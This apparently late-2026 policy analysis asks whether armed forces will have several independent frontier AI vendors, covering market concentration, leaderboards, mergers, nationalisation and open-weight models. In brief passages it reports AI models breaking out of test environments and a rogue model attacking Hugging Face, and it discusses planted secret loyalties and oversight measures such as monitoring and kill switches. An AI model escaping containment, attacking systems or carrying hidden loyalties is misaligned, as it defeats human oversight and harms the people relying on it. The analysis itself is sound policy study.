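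Anthropic devoted around two thirds of its computing to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, even though its customers wanted more than it could supply. These figures measure how much the companies are investing in research, but not how much faster the research goes when AI does it.

Other evidence counts against the idea that a lead sustains itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* noted that in November 2025 OpenAI expected to reach annualised revenue of $20 billion by the end of the year, more than four times what Anthropic hoped for. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about 70 per cent higher than OpenAI's. Revenue is a poor measure of model quality, but Anthropic would have struggled to overtake OpenAI so quickly if OpenAI's early lead had been compounding.

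Followers can also learn from the leader. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which still trailed the best American models but was good enough to alarm officials in Washington. They accused Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. According to Transformer, nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation. A leader could prevent distillation by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would give up the revenue from selling it.

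Leaders may also choose to slow down. Anthropic disclosed that it delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Such a delay gives rivals time to catch up, unless they delay too.

The feedback loop seems a serious possibility, though nobody has yet demonstrated it. It is also the part of the case that should worry a defence ministry most, because it could leave one developer far ahead before the ministry had time to find another supplier. Rising costs would probably take several years to force companies out.

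### Mergers and exits

If costs were already forcing developers out, we would expect some to merge or give up, but the large deals of 2026 do not appear to have reduced the number of frontier developers.

The deal that comes closest is SpaceX's purchase of xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. Elon Musk led both companies, and SpaceX was not a rival AI developer, so the number of developers stayed the same. But The Irish Times' *Musk’s SpaceX acquires xAI, giving company a combined valuation of $1.25tn* (2026) reported that xAI was burning around $1 billion a month. The merger gave it access to SpaceX's money, which is some evidence that staying at the frontier alone is hard.

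The combined company, SpaceXAI, has since agreed to rent Nvidia chips to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. A developer that rents computing to a rival has less for its own training, so such a deal could be an earlier sign than a merger that the developer is withdrawing from the frontier. But SpaceXAI may simply have more chips than it needs.

Most other purchases added a product or a team to a developer without removing a competitor. SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes coding software. Meta bought an app for running several coding agents at once (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*). *Staying the Course*, by aicentral, counts seven acquisitions by OpenAI and one by Anthropic in the first four months of 2026, mostly of small firms that made tools or applications.

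Nvidia's planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where people share models, would not remove a frontier developer either.

Cohere of Canada and Aleph Alpha of Germany, which have both developed their own models, signed a merger agreement in September 2026. Inc. Russia reports that regulators still have to approve it and that Aleph Alpha had already moved from competing as a developer of foundation models to helping organisations use AI. Cohere's annual recurring revenue was $240 million at the end of 2025, far too little to pay for frontier research. The merger would leave fewer small suppliers outside the United States and China, but would not reduce the number of frontier developers.

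Developers that have stopped competing at the frontier have mostly done so without a formal merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, and Amazon hired the chief executive of Adept. Both start-ups had been training their own large models. They continued to exist but stopped competing to build the best general-purpose models.

Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base its future models on Google's Gemini, according to Shivam's *AI in 2026*. Apple had never led the field, but few companies had more money to try. For a ministry that wants vendors with separate base models, Apple and Google now count as one vendor. Shivam also describes moves in the other direction by Amazon, which released an open-weight model, and Microsoft, which is investing in its own models.

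### What would show this view to be wrong

If rising costs will leave only one or two frontier developers, the others should start dropping out as the computing ordered in 2026 arrives and has to be paid for. The cost argument would be wrong if, by 2030, at least three separately owned developers were still training frontier models and paying for the research from their own sales, even though that research cost several times as much as in 2026.

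The argument from compounding leads would fail if AI came to do most of the research at the leading companies and the capability gap between the best and third-best developers still did not widen.

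## The case that several frontier developers will persist

No company has stayed clearly ahead in AI since early 2024, when OpenAI lost the lead it had held for about a year with GPT-4. People who expect several frontier developers to persist think this will continue. In their view, a company that falls behind can hire its rivals' staff, learn from their products, and find customers and investors who don't want to depend on the leader.

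### How followers keep up

Ideas spread between AI companies partly because employees change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, as did the founder of Thinking Machines Lab, a newer developer. In 2025 Meta staffed a new laboratory largely by hiring from its competitors. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, generally does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a rival. Researchers who change jobs can't take their old employer's model with them, but they know which experiments failed, so the new employer doesn't have to pay to repeat them.

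Reasoning models show how fast a method can spread between developers. OpenAI released its first, o1, in late 2024 and charged $15 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input. Within months DeepSeek released its own, R1, and charged $0.55. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a study of AI prices, Du (2026) takes this as a sign that o1's high price reflected a lack of competitors more than high costs.

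Followers can also learn from released models through distillation. AI Central's *A week of new models* describes a White House memo of April 2026 that accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. But followers can distill only the models they can use. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to about forty vetted partners, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The abilities most important to an army may therefore be the hardest for rivals to copy.

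Many customers don't need the best model, which leaves room for other developers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model, is already not worth its price for many tasks. The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #197*, in early December 2026, that he still mostly used the older Claude Opus 5.5 because he found OpenAI's newest model cleverer but less useful.

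Developers may also survive by being good at different things. On its release in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) use game theory to explain why such differences can last. In one of their examples, two developers compete on two skills, and each is four times as productive as the other at one of them. Neither gains by moving money into its rival's speciality, so each spends everything on its own.

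Real developers specialise much less than that. Raman and colleagues found some lasting strengths and weaknesses, but the differences between developers have shrunk recently, and OpenAI and Anthropic tend to be strong in the same categories. Specialisation therefore seems a weaker reason than the movement of staff and ideas to expect several developers to survive.

Finally, several very large companies fund different developers. Microsoft backed OpenAI, Amazon backed Anthropic, Google and Meta fund their own laboratories, and SpaceX bought xAI. Each would rather not buy a vital input from a competitor. In April 2026, five companies owned over two thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The industry is concentrated, but more than one company in it can keep a frontier developer going.

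### How close the followers are

Raman and colleagues measured the distance between models with data from LM Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026.

From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53 per cent, the gap to the twentieth by 61 per cent and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4 times, so the narrowing did not come only from the same few companies releasing more models. Under the usual chess rating formula, a model 100 points ahead wins about 64 per cent of its comparisons, so these developers lose to the leader only somewhat more often than they win.

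Developers also improved most where they were weakest. Being 10 points further behind the best rival in a category went with 4.8 more points of improvement at the next major release. Some of this improvement could be illusory, because when a model's rating is too low by chance, its successor will seem to have improved. Raman and colleagues estimated separately that this effect would account for only about 1 of the 4.8 points.

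The estimate is also limited to twelve developers, each with at least four major releases that had time to collect reliable ratings. It leaves out companies that gave up early, which are the ones that failed to catch up.

Raman and colleagues' theory of catching up also assumes that extra investment brings smaller and smaller improvements, so a follower gains more from the next dollar than the leader does. An intelligence feedback loop could reverse this. The convergence since 2024 is evidence that no such loop had done so by September 2026, but it is only weak evidence about whether one will.

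### Five developers or twenty

Three papers from 2026 measure how many developers share the market, and their answers differ widely.

Raman and colleagues calculated each AI developer's share of the tokens processed through OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use hundreds of models from different companies with one account. They converted these shares into an effective number of AI developers, which rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

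Du calculated the Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, for the inference market, the business of running trained models for customers. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent over the same period.

Akimitsu (2026) reports two further figures in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain. One is based on OpenRouter traffic on a single day in July 2026. The other is based on the number of frontier models each developer released in 2025, according to Epoch AI's records.

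Dividing 10,000 by each index gives the effective number of developers.

| What the shares measure | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Inference market, early 2023 (Du) | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Inference market, early 2026 (Du) | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| OpenRouter traffic, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Frontier models released in 2025 (Akimitsu) | about 490 | about 20 |

The market looks like one with about five equal developers when measured by business done, and about twenty when measured by models released. The second figure is higher because it gives every release the same weight, however many people use it. It also counts 164 models as frontier in 2025 alone, and only a few of those can have been near the best at any one time. Twenty is a fair estimate of how many organisations can train a large model, but not of how many could supply an army with one as good as its rivals have.

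Du's figure is more useful, though describing the market as five equal developers would still overstate how evenly it was divided. OpenAI alone had a third of the market, and the four largest companies together had 81 per cent. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, but uses an old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. Under the threshold of 1,800 that American agencies now use, the market is highly concentrated.

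### Who has held the lead

A stricter count includes only developers that have had the best model. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, and the median leader had held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

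All of those leaders came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In some of the changes, a company replaced its own model. Globaia, which runs a dashboard based on Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes between companies from March 2023 to November 2026.

When the lead changes, the old and new leaders can also be nearly tied. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a statistical method, recently adopted by Epoch, that estimates the probability that one model is better than another. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that, by this method, GPT-6 Astra had a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The frequent changes of leader are good evidence that the top companies are close in capability, but not that each new leader was better than the last.

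In autumn 2026 the same three companies were still competing for first place. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon brought Google closer to the top of Epoch's index in October than it had been since February. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score later that month.

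Google did better on a separate index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google finished close together at the top in January. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led until Fable 5.2 passed it. The scores were then 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 61 for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon.

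### The frontier developers in December 2026

| Developer | Leading model or family | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | First on Artificial Analysis' index, joint first on Epoch's |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Second on Artificial Analysis' index, joint first on Epoch's |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | One point behind OpenAI on Artificial Analysis' index |
| Meta | Muse | Competitive on cost, has never led Epoch's index |
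| SpaceXAI | Grok | Has never led Epoch's index |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ahead of Alibaba, behind the American leaders |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4 Max | Behind Moonshot |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are clearly at the frontier, and Meta is the most plausible fourth. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as the only developers whose models offer the best performance available at some price. But a model can be the best at its price without matching the best models overall, and one of Meta's November releases, Muse Ember, was a very cheap model for repetitive work.

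SpaceXAI has money and chips, but its place at the frontier looks less secure. In *AI #196*, Zvi suggests it should probably give up and rent out its computing power.

Many Chinese developers train their own models, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Baidu. But every model to top Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Zvi wrote in November that no open-weight model had yet matched the Fable class.

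Three frontier developers would just meet the working threshold of three independent vendors, if they pass the tests of independence. A state that wants a spare vendor would need Meta or another developer to catch up.

### What routing data leave out

The rise in the number of developers on OpenRouter may not reflect the whole market. Most people reach AI through a company's own app, and many large businesses buy directly from the developer or through a cloud company. None of that use goes through OpenRouter. Its users have chosen a service for switching between models, so they are probably more willing than most to try a new supplier.

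In April 2026 Epoch AI found that use of Claude had grown by over 40 per cent but was still far below use of ChatGPT. Traffic was more evenly spread among providers on OpenRouter, where the largest had 19 per cent in July.

OpenRouter's traffic is also a poor guide to what a defence ministry could buy. Akimitsu reports that Chinese developers had about 66 per cent of it in July 2026 and American developers about 33 per cent. Much of the variety therefore comes from models that the American armed forces are unlikely to accept, and a ministry in Beijing would be unlikely to accept the American models.

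This objection seems right about the usage figures, and Raman and colleagues acknowledge that OpenRouter covers only part of real use. The objection doesn't affect their finding, based on LM Arena votes, that models have become closer in quality, or the count of developers that have led Epoch's index.

### From benchmarks to military work

Models with similar ratings on LM Arena may still differ in how well they perform military tasks. Raman and colleagues used eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing, and none involves flying a drone or planning a battle. The ratings might also converge because voters can no longer tell two good answers apart. If most people ask easy questions, a model that is much better at hard ones will be rated only slightly higher.

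More demanding tests give mixed results. Kan and colleagues built one such test, GDPx, from 206 tasks in eleven fields, including cybersecurity and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out government work, so even this broad test is of little relevance to what a ministry would buy.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A high benchmark rank does not guarantee that a model can do a particular job.

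The public benchmark closest to military use may be Artificial Analysis' experimental robotics test, which measures how well language models understand and plan actions in the physical world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Fable 5.2 scored 75. The gap is small, but the test has no opponent trying to jam or deceive the machine.

Some evidence suggests that serious cybersecurity ability extends well beyond the top three developers. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Epoch's researchers could not get the same result with Chrome.

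Benchmarks are reasonable evidence that several developers can train a capable general-purpose model, but a ministry would have to run its own trials to learn whether two of them could field equally good drones.

### Dependence on funding

Today's competition depends on how long investors and parent companies keep funding it, since OpenAI is still losing money and Anthropic only roughly breaks even. Falling prices also put developers that arrive late at a disadvantage. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. Du estimates that the price of cheaper models halves about every 13 months, although individual prices vary widely around that trend. At that rate, a developer that reaches a given level six months late would get about 27 per cent less for it. Du found no such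 clear decline for the most expensive models, so the leaders have been better protected from falling prices.

If investors lost confidence in AI, several developers could run short of money at once. OpenAI would be among the most exposed, and losing it would leave only two of the current three. But a shortage of money would also force the leaders to spend less, which would make the frontier cheaper to reach. A company with profits from other businesses, such as Meta, might then find it easier to catch up than it does now.

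Funding is the most serious of the three objections because it concerns the developers themselves, not just how people measure them. The movement of staff and ideas makes catching up cheaper, but developers still need money for computing.

### A lead that lasts

This view would be wrong if one developer held the record on Epoch's index for at least a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and the third-best developer ended that year more than eight points back and still falling further behind. Eight points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A long lead of one or two points would not disprove this view, because the other developers would still be close.

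## The case that governments will decide how many developers there are

Even if the market can pay for three frontier developers, a government could merge them into one. Some people expect this because they doubt that any state will let private companies control a technology that can break into foreign networks and direct weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known prediction of this kind in a 2024 essay.

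Some heads of AI companies take the idea seriously. In March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said it might be better if building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) were a government project. He added that this didn't seem very likely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

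Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, also thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies. He argues that nationalisation usually begins with smaller steps, such as equity stakes, subsidies and control over who gets computing power, and that by this definition it has already begun. That definition is too broad for counting vendors. A subsidy can save a developer that would otherwise have closed, so state involvement may raise the number of vendors as well as lower it.

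### What each instrument does

A government can reduce the number of developers, or it can leave the number unchanged and gain the power to direct them all together. Both weaken the balance between vendors, but a ministry that only counts companies will miss the loss of independence in the second case.

| Instrument | Number of developers | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | Unchanged, unless the state merges them | Lost, because they have one owner |
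| One merged project | Falls to one | Lost |
| Minority shareholding | Unchanged | Little effect without votes, more with board seats |
| Compulsory direction under emergency law | Unchanged | Reduced while the orders last |
| Licensing | May fall | Reduced if one office can halt every developer |
| Privileged early access | Unchanged | Little effect, unless officials can alter the models |

If a state nationalised three laboratories but kept them apart, it would still have three separately trained models. This would give some protection against a laboratory director who planted a secret loyalty in one of them, but none against a president who gave all three directors the same order.

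Forcing companies to do government work has a similar weakness. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that presidents could make companies put defence orders ahead of other work. Under such a law, each company keeps its own owners and models, but one office can decide what all of them work on.

Licensing could reduce the number of frontier developers if officials refused or withdrew a licence, perhaps because a company had displeased them. The expense of following the rules is a smaller danger, because the paperwork would cost little next to the tens of billions of dollars a year that these developers spend on computing.

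Early access, where officials get a model before the public does, need not harm developers and could help a ministry compare vendors. It becomes dangerous if only a head of government has access to a model far better than anyone else's.

Some compromises also preserve less independence than they seem to. One is a central project that trains the base model and lets private companies adapt and sell it. Another is a rule requiring the leading developer to sell the weights of its older models to its rivals. Both could keep many companies in business, but if a loyalty had been planted in the shared weights, buying from several companies that built on them would protect security forces no better than buying from one.

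### One Western project or several

Both of those compromises appear in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, which remains the most careful comparison of the two arrangements. Hadshar and Davidson consider how merging the West's AGI projects into one would affect racing, the security of model weights, and the concentration of power.

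A merger would end the race between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to get ahead. Hadshar and Davidson expect this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could slow separate companies down. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research.

Merging developers into one government project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling the West's computing power might speed up American development and give the United States a longer lead, which it could later use to pause development. But China might respond by centralising too, and a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might also find it hard to stop when stopping mattered most.

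A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, and it could draw on the government's own expertise. It would also be a more attractive target, so foreign states might attack it earlier and harder. A very large project could be more exposed than several small ones because it would have more staff and buildings. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the model weights would be harder to steal, but the motive to steal them would be stronger. They think a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than China.

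They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any of several rivals, and no competitor would push it to sell its best models to everyone else. It would also be closer to the government. They point out that there is only one president, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely each will be tied to the White House.

A government could impose checks on a single project, such as limits on its legal powers or a duty to sell access to its models. Hadshar and Davidson reply that these checks would be policies, which a government can reverse. A company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, whatever the government's policy is.

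They conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but that it is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power. They say they would change their minds if they found that only a central project could be made secure enough, that governments would fail to regulate a race between companies, or that a single project could be designed to reliably prevent a coup. They had seen no convincing plan for such a project.

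The security objection has grown stronger since 2024. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said after the November 2026 elections that it seemed entirely possible that the Chinese government was already stealing model weights from American companies. But he proposed a law requiring the companies to fix their security before training more powerful models. If such a law would work, the risk of theft is a reason for stricter rules rather than a merger.

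The fullest reply is Forethought's own *An international project to develop AGI*. It tentatively favours a single project run by a coalition of democracies and modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite network. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The resulting monopoly would let the developers slow down while AI was improving fastest.

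The plan relies on internal checks instead of rival developers. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

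These checks might stop an American president from taking sole control of the project. They would do less against a secret loyalty, because the allies would be voting on a model that the project's own staff had built. The author describes the note as unfinished and says in a footnote that they have become more hesitant about the idea since writing it.

### Who could check a single project

Hadshar and Davidson say that a single project could probably install secret loyalties more easily, because fewer independent people would have the expertise to expose them. A lone leading developer poses the same problem.

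Some outsiders, such as academics, former employees and foreign developers, might still be able to check the project's systems. But the project would control their access to the weights and training data, and it might also have the best auditing tools.

A government could reduce the problem by paying for a second, separately staffed laboratory with enough computing power to examine the first one's models. The second laboratory would need to train capable models of its own to do this well, so the country would again have two developers.

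### The American debate in 2026

The political debate in Washington has mostly been about money and safety, with little attention to coups. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public take a 50 per cent stake in the largest developers. The public would acquire the stake through a one-time tax paid in stock, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI*. The shares would go into a public fund with voting rights and "equal representation on each company's board".

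The number of companies would stay the same, but the fund would be a large shareholder in each of them. With half the votes, it could block a decision at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, though it would need support from some private shareholders to pass one. Government directors could be useful against a chief executive who was planning a coup, because they could demand an audit. But if a president controlled the fund, he would have influence inside every vendor that was supposed to be able to resist him.

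Fortune (2026) reported that the bill would require companies to separate their AI work from their other businesses, so that the public's stake was only in AI. Google and Meta pay for frontier research partly from advertising profits. If the separation ended that funding, it could remove the developers best able to survive a loss of investor confidence. The bill was unlikely to become law, according to Fortune.

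Donald Trump raised a milder version of Sanders's idea in the same week that critics were attacking it. On 5 June he said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). His administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

By July OpenAI had reportedly offered the government a 5 per cent stake in itself, then worth about $42.6 billion (Techdirt, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*, 2026). Altman reportedly wanted the other leading developers to do the same (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A 5 per cent stake without board seats would give a president little formal power over the companies, though he might treat it as a reason to call their chief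 executives more often.

Adam Thierer argues against all of these plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, where the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" nationalisation, where it takes equity or a share of profits. He says officials who co-own AI systems would have to decide which companies deserve support and which technical approaches get developed. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

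Thierer's argument is about innovation, but it applies to vendor diversity too. A government with shares in three developers has a financial reason to favour them over a fourth. The argument seems less persuasive against a government holding a small, equal stake in every developer, particularly if the shares carry no votes.

Trump chose self-regulation. On 29 September, he and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models had broken out of their test environments.

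In a safety accord signed with Trump, six AI companies each agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the arrangement. The companies will also meet regularly to set common standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The accord does not change the number of developers and barely affects their independence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe one testing method. That makes it weak as regulation, but also means a plotter can't compromise every developer's audits by corrupting one office. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

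A month later, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argued that the companies were too dangerous to leave with their owners. He says a draft bill backed by Anthropic would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he adds that the owners should get no compensation and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take control.

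The Fifth Amendment would be an obstacle to confiscation without payment, because it requires compensation when the government takes private property. Nationalisation would also do nothing to prevent a coup by the government itself. Ackerman worries that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, but if the government owned the developers, a president attempting a coup would need fewer people to cooperate.

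### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes new AI laws more likely from January 2027 but still difficult to pass. Wiblin counts 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Overriding Trump's veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat agreed, the party would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

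National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes Democratic proposals that range from federal safety standards to a charter for AI companies like the one banks need, and expects hearings and demands for documents to come first. Support for public ownership has grown slightly. The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks* reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator, backs a 50 per cent public stake and an agency to evaluate frontier models before release.

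None of these proposals would merge the developers, but a measure with broader support could still weaken the balance between them. Wiblin sees signs that large majorities might support mandatory "kill switches" for AI. If a single office controlled every company's switch, someone who seized that office could shut down the models of all the vendors that were supposed to resist him. A safer design would give each developer its own switch, or require several officials from different branches of government to act together.

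A disaster could change the politics quickly. Wiblin expects that after a bad enough incident the public would demand that governments "ban superintelligence". Such a ban would stop the leading developers from training stronger models but would not shut them down, and others might catch up while it lasted. A government could instead respond to the same fear by creating a single project, which would leave the country with one developer.

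### What nuclear weapons and steel suggest

People who expect a single project often compare AI to the atomic bomb. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, with companies such as DuPont working as contractors. The government kept control after the war. In 1946 Congress gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, a monopoly on producing the material for bombs.

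Even so, the Commission opened a second weapons laboratory in 1952, at Livermore, California, after the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence pressed for a competitor to Los Alamos. The two laboratories produced rival designs and came to review each other's work. They were independent enough to find each other's mistakes, but both answered to the Commission, so they could not have checked an abuse of power by the government.

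The comparison is weak in one respect. The government paid for the bomb from the start and was its only customer. Frontier AI developers already have private owners and millions of customers, so a government would have to take private property to centralise them.

In April 1952, when a strike threatened steel supplies for the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the steel mills. The companies' own managers kept running them on the government's behalf. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the mills without authority from Congress. The episode suggests that an American president would probably need a new law to take over the AI companies, and that even a successful seizure could leave them as separate organisations.

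### When rivals agree to slow down

Developers might also start acting together without any change of ownership. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked governments to help slow the race between companies and between countries. Altman also favours federal rules for the most powerful developers. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, suspects that they want the state to take over their legal and financial risks, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026).

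Whatever the motives, an agreement to slow down would preserve the number of developers and might help followers survive. If the leader may not train beyond a certain level, the others have time to reach it. They would then be closer in ability, as vendors must be to check one another. Such an agreement also would not spread a secret loyalty, because each company would still train its own model.

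How much independence the companies lose depends on what else they agree on. A limit on the size of training runs is fairly harmless. Common rules for how models respond to government orders would be more worrying, because any loophole in the rules would exist in every vendor's systems. Shared safety methods could also leave the vendors with the same blind spots. And executives who meet regularly to coordinate their plans have more opportunity to collude.

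Rivals who agree to restrict what they produce risk breaking antitrust law, so AI developers would probably need the government's permission for such an agreement. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central body could approve any attempt to train a much more capable model. That body could delay every developer at once, but it would not control the models they had already supplied to the army. As long as that remained true, the companies would still count as separate vendors for the purpose of guarding against most coup plots.

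### The sign of a single project

The clearest sign that a single project was coming would be developers pooling their computing power for training. If at least two of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped their separate frontier training runs and moved the chips into one programme under government direction, a merger would be under way, even if the companies kept their names. Government stakes in developers, hearings and even emergency orders would not show this, because they are compatible with there being several developers.

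No such transfer had happened by early December 2026, and one seems unlikely in the next two years without a disaster or a war. But a ministry should not wait for one before acting, because once the developers train only one model between them, rebuilding a second team could take years.

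## The case that open-weight models can supply the missing vendors

A company can sell an AI model to an army without training its own. It can download an open-weight model, adapt it to military work and install it in a drone. If enough companies did this, a ministry could choose among a dozen vendors even if mergers or a national project left only one or two frontier developers.

### The argument for open weights

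The best-known statement of the case is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that 25 companies and organisations signed on 24 July. Signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Reflection AI, a start-up that former Google DeepMind researchers founded to build open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among these first signatories, as Constantin noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). By early August the list had grown to 235 names, including OpenAI's, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

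The letter is about business, but much of it applies to armed forces. The signatories say that open weights free customers from dependence on one provider. A developer that sells access over the internet can cut a customer off, but it can't remove a model from a ministry's own servers. Open weights helped Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, when a rogue OpenAI model attacked it in July. Hugging Face said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because closed ones restricted cybersecurity work, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). An army resisting a coup might likewise need a model to do something its developer had forbidden.

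The signatories also point out that a start-up can build on an open model without paying to train one from scratch. They warn that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure", which is similar to the argument for vendor diversity.

Nvidia and Reflection, which both supply the Pentagon, also present openness as a security advantage. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that open source "frankly enhanced" safety and security, TechSpot reported. Roslyn Layton, a technology policy researcher, argued in Federal News Network that officials can test an open model for bias and check that it follows the rules of engagement, while the military may not fully understand a closed one.

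Many people already adapt open models. By August 2026 Hugging Face hosted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, and users had been adding roughly 180 to 210 a day, according to Constellation Research. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* notes that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives.

Most of these are small modifications. Of the 134,553 Qwen derivatives in a Hugging Face dataset, 70 per cent are adapters, which are add-on files that adjust a model's behaviour without changing its original parameters, and another 7 per cent are compressed copies. Very few of the people who made these derivatives could supply an army, but the numbers show how cheap it is to produce a new version of someone else's model.

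### From a base model to a fielded system

Whether a derivative is independent depends on how much of the original model its maker changes. An open model typically goes through these steps before it is used in a weapon.

| Step | Who usually does it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on large amounts of data | Base developer | Almost everything the model knows and can do |
| The developer's own later training | Base developer | How the model reasons, what it refuses and whom it obeys |
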